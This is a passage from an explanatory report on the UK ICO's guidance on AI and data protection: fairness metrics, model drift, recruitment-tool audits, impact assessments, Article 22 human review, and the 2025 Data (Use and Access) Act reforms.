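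The ICO made a second technical mistake in this part of the annex by treating precision and specificity as the same thing. Its own glossary defines precision as the percentage of cases identified as positive that really are positive. Specificity is the percentage of truly negative cases that the model identifies as negative. In the table, where repayment is the positive case, precision is 89% for group A and 67% for group B, while specificity is 80% and 60%.

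The ICO also suggested that a system for medical diagnosis might prioritise precision "to avoid false negatives", which are sick patients whom the system classes as healthy. But false negatives lower recall, the share of truly positive cases that the system finds, as the glossary again shows. A system that flagged only the single most obvious case would have perfect precision and miss every other sick patient. This error is more dangerous than the one about equalised odds, since a hospital that took the advice literally could choose the system that misses more patients.

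The ICO made a stronger case about accuracy in general. It said that an organisation "cannot simply trade off fairness in favour of statistical accuracy", because a model may accurately reproduce a discriminatory pattern. Better risk predictions may also let a car insurer personalise its prices more closely, leaving some customers unable to afford cover.

### Drift, monitoring and retirement

A model that passes every test at launch can become unfair without anyone changing it. The ICO described three kinds of drift. Covariate drift is a change in the people the model is used on or the inputs it receives, as when a bank that trained its model on middle-aged borrowers starts advertising to students. Label drift is a change in how common each outcome is, while the people with each outcome have the same features as before. Concept drift is a change in the link between features and outcome. For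 instance, if secure part-time jobs became common, part-time work would no longer predict default as it used to.

The ICO's example of label drift was a rising ratio of predicted loan approvals to refusals. That is a useful warning sign, but a shift towards stronger applicants, which is covariate drift, would produce the same rise. To tell the two apart, the bank needs to know who later repaid, and it can't fully know that for a five-year loan until the five years are over.

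Emergent bias comes from the system's interaction with its surroundings after launch. For example, a social media system may promote sensational posts because users favour them. Staff who rely on a model may also bring their own biases to its recommendations, and their decisions can become training data for the model. The ICO wanted organisations to monitor performance across groups, more often where mistakes do more damage, and to give people a simple way to contest decisions. It also warned against reusing a model for a purpose or population its developers did not intend. A landlord who bought the bank's model to screen tenants would risk inaccurate results and a breach of purpose limitation.

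The guidance is briefest on the last stage, when a system is retired. An organisation may need to retire a system that misses its benchmarks, no longer serves its purpose or has caused harm. It should then erase or anonymise the personal data in a way that others can verify. For a system that cannot be allowed to fail, such as one that processes payments between banks, the organisation should plan the replacement at the design stage.

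### What the ICO found in recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO carried out consensual audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. The tools found candidates, screened applications or scored people through games and interviews. The auditors left out generative AI and biometric uses such as emotion detection in video interviews. They worked mainly from policies, interviews and documents. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, covering security, contracts and transparency as well as fairness. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part.

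Many companies tested for bias and could generally show what they had changed when they found it. They often used the "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. This test is weak on its own. The lending model in the table would pass it because the approval rates are equal.

Several companies guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, often from names, instead of asking. The guesses worked only for broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and the companies generally could not show that the guesses were reliable enough to detect bias. The companies often had no lawful basis for guessing, and candidates often did not know about it. The ICO concluded that inferred data is not accurate enough for monitoring bias and does not comply with the law. This is hard to reconcile with its suggestion in Annex A that organisations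 might monitor performance by proxies such as postcodes. The difference may be that comparing postcodes does not attach an ethnicity to anyone. In 2024 the ICO proposed an optional survey of candidates after the recruitment process as an alternative to guessing.

One company let recruiters filter candidates by its guesses of their gender and ethnicity, which the ICO considered unlikely to be fair. It had not tested its search tool for bias itself, and the outside firm it hired had used only artificial data. Another company had launched a tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on it being "at least better than random". The ICO was fairly lenient because the tool only gave human recruiters indicative grades for candidates, but it said this standard would usually not be enough for a tool that makes decisions alone.

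The audits are good evidence that suppliers had gaps in their testing, but weaker evidence of how common those gaps were. The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO mostly reported its findings as applying to "many" or "several" of them.

The ICO then turned to employers, more than 30 of which spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) dates the report's publication to 31 March 2026. The ICO stressed that this was not an audit or investigation. Its main finding concerned decisions made without meaningful human involvement. On bias, the report's chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination* was fairly positive. Many employers said that they asked developers about bias testing, ran their own trials and kept monitoring the results, sometimes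 with monthly reviews. Most of the tools included an optional demographic question at the end, and employers used the answers to check for bias, not to choose candidates.

One employer used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates green, amber or red. The ICO found no evidence that the employer periodically reviewed the ratings for accuracy or bias, or tracked how often a human reviewer offered a job to someone with a red rating. Without that figure, the employer could not tell whether its reviewers ever overruled the tool.

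The ICO did not fully explore how accurate the employers' tools were, because it had covered accuracy in the 2024 audits. But those audits excluded generative AI, and more recent outside testing gives some reason for concern. *Humanless Resources?*, published by Privacy International in July 2026, describes tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic AI-written CVs also scored higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information.

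## Accountability, transparency, automated decisions and the proposed law reforms

An organisation that tests its model for bias still has to record what it found, tell people how it uses their data and give them a way to challenge its decisions. The 2023 revision changed the guidance on these duties much less than the guidance on fairness. These passages were also the most likely to be affected by a change in the law, because a week before the revision ministers had introduced a Bill that would have rewritten several of the rules the ICO was explaining.

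### What a DPIA for AI should contain

The ICO expected AI to be risky enough to require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) "in the vast majority of cases". An organisation that thought its system was an exception still had to write down why.

The DPIA has to describe how data flows through the system, where automated decisions may affect people, how large the margins of error are, and which stages involve humans and what they do. The organisation must also show that its use of AI is driven by a reasoned argument that AI is a sensible answer to a real problem, "not by the mere availability of the technology". It scores each risk by likelihood and severity and records how it will address it. If a high risk remains that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data.

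Most of the guidance on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) was already in the ICO's February 2020 draft. The ICO said it had added content on DPIAs in 2023, but it did not mark the new sentences. In what is probably the most important addition, the ICO asks organisations for evidence that they considered less risky ways to achieve the same purpose, and for their reasons for not choosing them. An employer that wants software to sift 1,000 applications might have to explain why it could not use three fixed eligibility questions or a short work sample instead. The ICO thought this especially relevant to organisations that rely on legitimate interests or a public task as their lawful basis, because both require the processing to be necessary. The exercise is useful, but the employer assesses its own alternatives and has no legal duty to publish the result.

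The ICO also asked organisations to consider two kinds of harm. Allocative harm comes from how a system distributes goods and opportunities, as when a recruitment tool rates men as suitable more often than women. Representational harm comes from stereotyping or denigrating a group, as when image recognition software puts racist labels on someone's holiday photos. The fairness metrics in Annex A compare predictions and error rates between groups, so they are much better at detecting allocative harm than representational harm. For example, a tool could shortlist every group at the same rate and still write demeaning summaries of some applicants.

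Organisations should seek the views of the people whose data they will use, unless there is a good reason not to, such as commercial confidentiality. They should also reassess the DPIA if circumstances change, for example if the population changes. The ICO called such a change "concept drift" here, although under the definitions in its annex it would usually be covariate drift.

### Responsibility for AI from a supplier

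Many organisations buy their AI, which makes it harder to say who owes which duties. The controller is whoever actually makes the main decisions about the data, whatever the contract says, although a processor may choose technical details such as the programming language. The same company can be both a controller and a processor. In one of the ICO's examples, a supplier trains an image classifier and lets clients send it pictures. The supplier is likely to be a controller for the training, but for each classification the client is more likely to be the controller and the supplier a processor.

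The ICO also listed decisions that might make an organisation a controller, including what data to train on, what to predict, and how to trade false positives against false negatives. The supplier of a ready-made CV-screening tool makes all of these decisions before it has any clients, and they affect every score the tool produces. The supplier might therefore be a controller of the scoring under the list, but it is probably a processor under the image example. The ICO did not resolve this. It described such questions as outside the scope of the guidance and promised to deal with them in later products. The revised text, published in March 2023, still said the ICO would explore them when it reviewed its cloud computing guidance "in 2021". Vallance's review had asked for clarification on much the same point.

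An organisation that buys an AI tool remains accountable for its own use of it. The ICO expected the buyer to evaluate the supplier's trade-offs independently and, as good practice, to choose another product if it could not tell whether this one complied. The ICO's successor, the Information Commission, has since been more explicit about suppliers' assurances. Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), says that organisations need evidence about data sources, responsibilities and controls, and should not rely on contractual assurances alone. It adds that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an AI agent run a campaign.

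### The transparency chapter

The one-page transparency chapter is mostly a reminder of existing duties. An organisation must tell people why it is processing their data, how long it will keep the data and who will receive it. If it collects the data directly from them, it must tell them when it does so, before it trains a model on the data or applies a model to them. If it gets the data elsewhere, it must tell them within a reasonable period of no more than a month, or sooner if it contacts them or discloses the data to someone else. A recruiter that builds a database from online profiles therefore has at most a month to inform the people in it.

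Apart from the mention of training, this restates part of Articles 13 and 14 of the UK GDPR. Those articles also required an organisation making Article 22 decisions to give people meaningful information about the logic involved. A rejected applicant would probably care more about that than about retention periods, but the chapter does not mention it. The chapter also does not discuss employers that want to train a model on CVs they collected years ago for another purpose.

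The ICO deferred to *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* because it had already addressed the core issues there. The 2020 document sets out six kinds of explanation, covering the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data behind it, and what the organisation did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's wider impact. Copying all this into the new chapter would have left the ICO with two long texts to keep consistent, but the chapter could easily have included a short list of the six with a line on when each is useful.

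### Article 22 and human review

As it stood in March 2023, Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they were necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The organisation also had to tell people about the processing, offer a simple way to obtain human intervention or challenge the decision, and check regularly that the system worked as intended. The ICO gave entitlement to housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, and automated decisions on job offers and mortgage applications as examples of similarly significant ones.

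It is often unclear whether a decision is "solely automated". The ICO told organisations to ask what the actual decision is, when the human acts, and the context in which the system operates.

Suppose an employer's screening tool scores 1,000 job applications and emails a rejection to the lowest 800. Recruiters read the other 200 and choose whom to interview. The ICO looked for the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person, and for the 800 that step is the score, even though people make every job offer. A member of staff uploading the CVs doesn't change this, because they are only supplying data, not reviewing the result. In most cases, the ICO said, human review has to come after the automated output and relate to the actual outcome.

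If the employer asks a recruiter to approve the 800 rejections and she does so in half an hour, she has a little over two seconds for each, which is not enough to read a CV. This is rubber-stamping, and the decisions remain solely automated for the purposes of Article 22. Otherwise, any organisation could avoid the article by having someone click to approve each decision. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to disagree with the tool, and the ICO wanted the DPIA to record that decisions can be overturned. The context also matters, for instance whether the recruiter sees the whole application or only a red mark beside a name.

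A tool that only ranks applicants is a harder case. It rejects no one, but if recruiters always stop reading after the first 200, a low rank has the same result as a rejection. The ICO's wording suggests that Article 22 could apply here too, although the ICO did not say how much influence counts as overwhelming.

If the article applies, the employer needs one of the three grounds. To rely on the contract ground, it would have to show that automated rejection is necessary for entering into a contract, not just cheaper. Consent is as doubtful here as it is for special category data. In March 2023 the safer course was therefore to make the human review genuine.

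### The Bill introduced a week earlier

The government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill on 8 March 2023. It replaced a first version from July 2022, and both followed from the 2021 consultation. The table compares the Bill with the law the ICO's guidance explained and with the Act Parliament eventually passed.

| Subject | Law in March 2023 | No. 2 Bill | 2025 Act |
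|---|---|---|---|
| Significant automated decisions | Three permitted grounds | Generally allowed with safeguards; tighter limits for special category data | Much the same as the Bill |
| Impact assessments | DPIA; organisation must consult the ICO if high risk remains | Shorter "assessment of high risk processing"; consulting the ICO optional | DPIA kept |
| Data protection officer | Independent adviser, compulsory for some organisations | A "senior responsible individual" from senior management, for public bodies and high-risk processing | Data protection officer kept |
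| Regulator | One Commissioner holds all the powers | A commission with a board; ministers could set strategic priorities | A commission with a board, without that ministerial power |

The ICO was thus advising organisations to seek the views of people affected, and to record their data protection officer's opinion, while ministers were proposing to remove both the duty to seek those views and the role of data protection officer. It had little choice but to interpret the law in force, since a Bill changes nobody's duties until it becomes law, but it promised that its guidance would reflect "upcoming changes in relation to AI regulation and data protection". Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, thought that applying the guidance's principles correctly from the outset would help to future-proof a company's use of AI. That was a fair prediction for the material on human review, because the Bill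 would have made "meaningful human involvement" the statutory test, but it was less accurate for the three grounds in Article 22, which the Bill would have removed for most data.

Ministers estimated that the Bill would save the economy £4.7 billion over ten years and presented it as a way to reduce paperwork while keeping high standards. The case for relaxing the rules on automated decisions outlasted the Bill. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, which discusses the later Act, explains that the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles, since automation can make decisions faster and more consistent.

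Privacy groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, opposed the Bill. The main objection to its provisions on automated decisions was that they moved the burden from the organisation to the person affected. In the screening example, the employer would no longer need one of the three grounds before it rejected 800 people by machine. If one in twenty of them challenged the result, a human would review 40 cases and the other 760 rejections would stand without review.

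The ICO's position softened between 2021 and 2023, partly because the proposals became more moderate. In its 2021 response, it opposed a suggestion to remove Article 22 and warned that some of the plans for its own structure threatened its independence. The Bill replaced Article 22 instead of removing it. John Edwards, who became Commissioner in 2022, welcomed the Bill in March 2023 and supported its aims.

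Later evidence from recruitment partly supports both sides. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) summarises the ICO's finding that many employers who claimed to include human review did so inconsistently or superficially. Supporters of reform can argue that the old rule encouraged employers to pretend that humans were reviewing decisions, which protected no one. But applicants often did not know that a machine had made the decision, so a right to challenge it is of little use to them. The critics seem to have the stronger argument on this point, unless the regulator enforces the duty to inform people.

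The Bill passed the Commons in November 2023 and reached the Lords. It fell when the parliamentary session ended on 24 May 2024, ahead of the general election.

### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The new Labour government revived parts of the Bill in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Most of its data protection provisions needed secondary legislation to take effect, as DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) explains. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) set the starting date as 5 February 2026. NEPIC's *The Commencement No. 6 Regulations are now in force* (2026) lists section 80, the new framework for automated decisions, among the provisions in force. The ICO has since confirmed that all of the Act's data protection provisions are in force, although its notice, on the page *Rights related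 to automated decision making including profiling*, misdates both the Act and its Royal Assent to 2026.

Section 80 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) states that the new articles are not retroactive, so an automated rejection from January 2026 still falls under Article 22. An employer can now rely on its legitimate interests to reject applicants automatically, but must give them information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

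Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on special category data. The organisation needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the screening tool uses health data to interpret a gap in employment, the employer can't rely on its legitimate interests alone. The same may be true of a tool that infers health or ethnicity while calculating a score, which would make the ICO's advice on hidden inferences more important than it was in 2023.

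The Act also replaced the ICO with the Information Commission, which took over on 30 September 2026, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission has the same role and powers, but its executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions the Commissioner used to make alone. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) notes that the Act also requires the regulator to have regard to the promotion of innovation.

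### The guidance now and its planned replacement

The 2023 text was still on the ICO's website on 31 January 2026, under a notice that, because of the Act, it was "under review and may be subject to change". The July 2026 version of the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, lists neither an update to it nor its withdrawal. The 2023 text is therefore probably still the regulator's general guidance on AI, but its chapter on Article 22 describes a provision that no longer exists. A company that relied on that chapter would think it needed one of the three old grounds, and might miss the new safeguards. The ICO said in *Our plans for new and updated guidance* that work arising from the Act had forced it to give other guidance a lower priority.

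New guidance on automated decisions is further along. The ICO (2026) consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The draft, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so the employer whose reviewer spends two seconds on each case would be no better off than before. It also requires more of explanations than the 2023 transparency chapter does. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) notes that people must receive "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", and that repeating a privacy notice is not enough. A rejected applicant should learn which aspects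 of her own case influenced the result.

The ICO originally planned to publish the final version in spring 2026. By July it had moved the date to winter 2026, and on 13 November the Information Commission still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The draft will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), in the Data Protection Act, requires the regulator to prepare such a code if the Secretary of State requires it by regulations. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that ministers made the regulations on 16 April, laid them before Parliament on 21 April and brought them into force on 12 May. Breaking the code will not in itself be unlawful, but it will carry more weight than the 2023 text because a court must take it into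 account where it is relevant.

Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) expected the code to be published later that year. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) said the code was still in preparation and advised companies to start assessing their systems without waiting for it. The regulator has meanwhile turned to AI agents, and Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026) reported a six-week call for evidence on them in October. In mid-November the Information Commission was still gathering findings for the code. A finished code normally has to be before Parliament for 40 days before the regulator can issue it, so this one is very unlikely to take effect before 2027.
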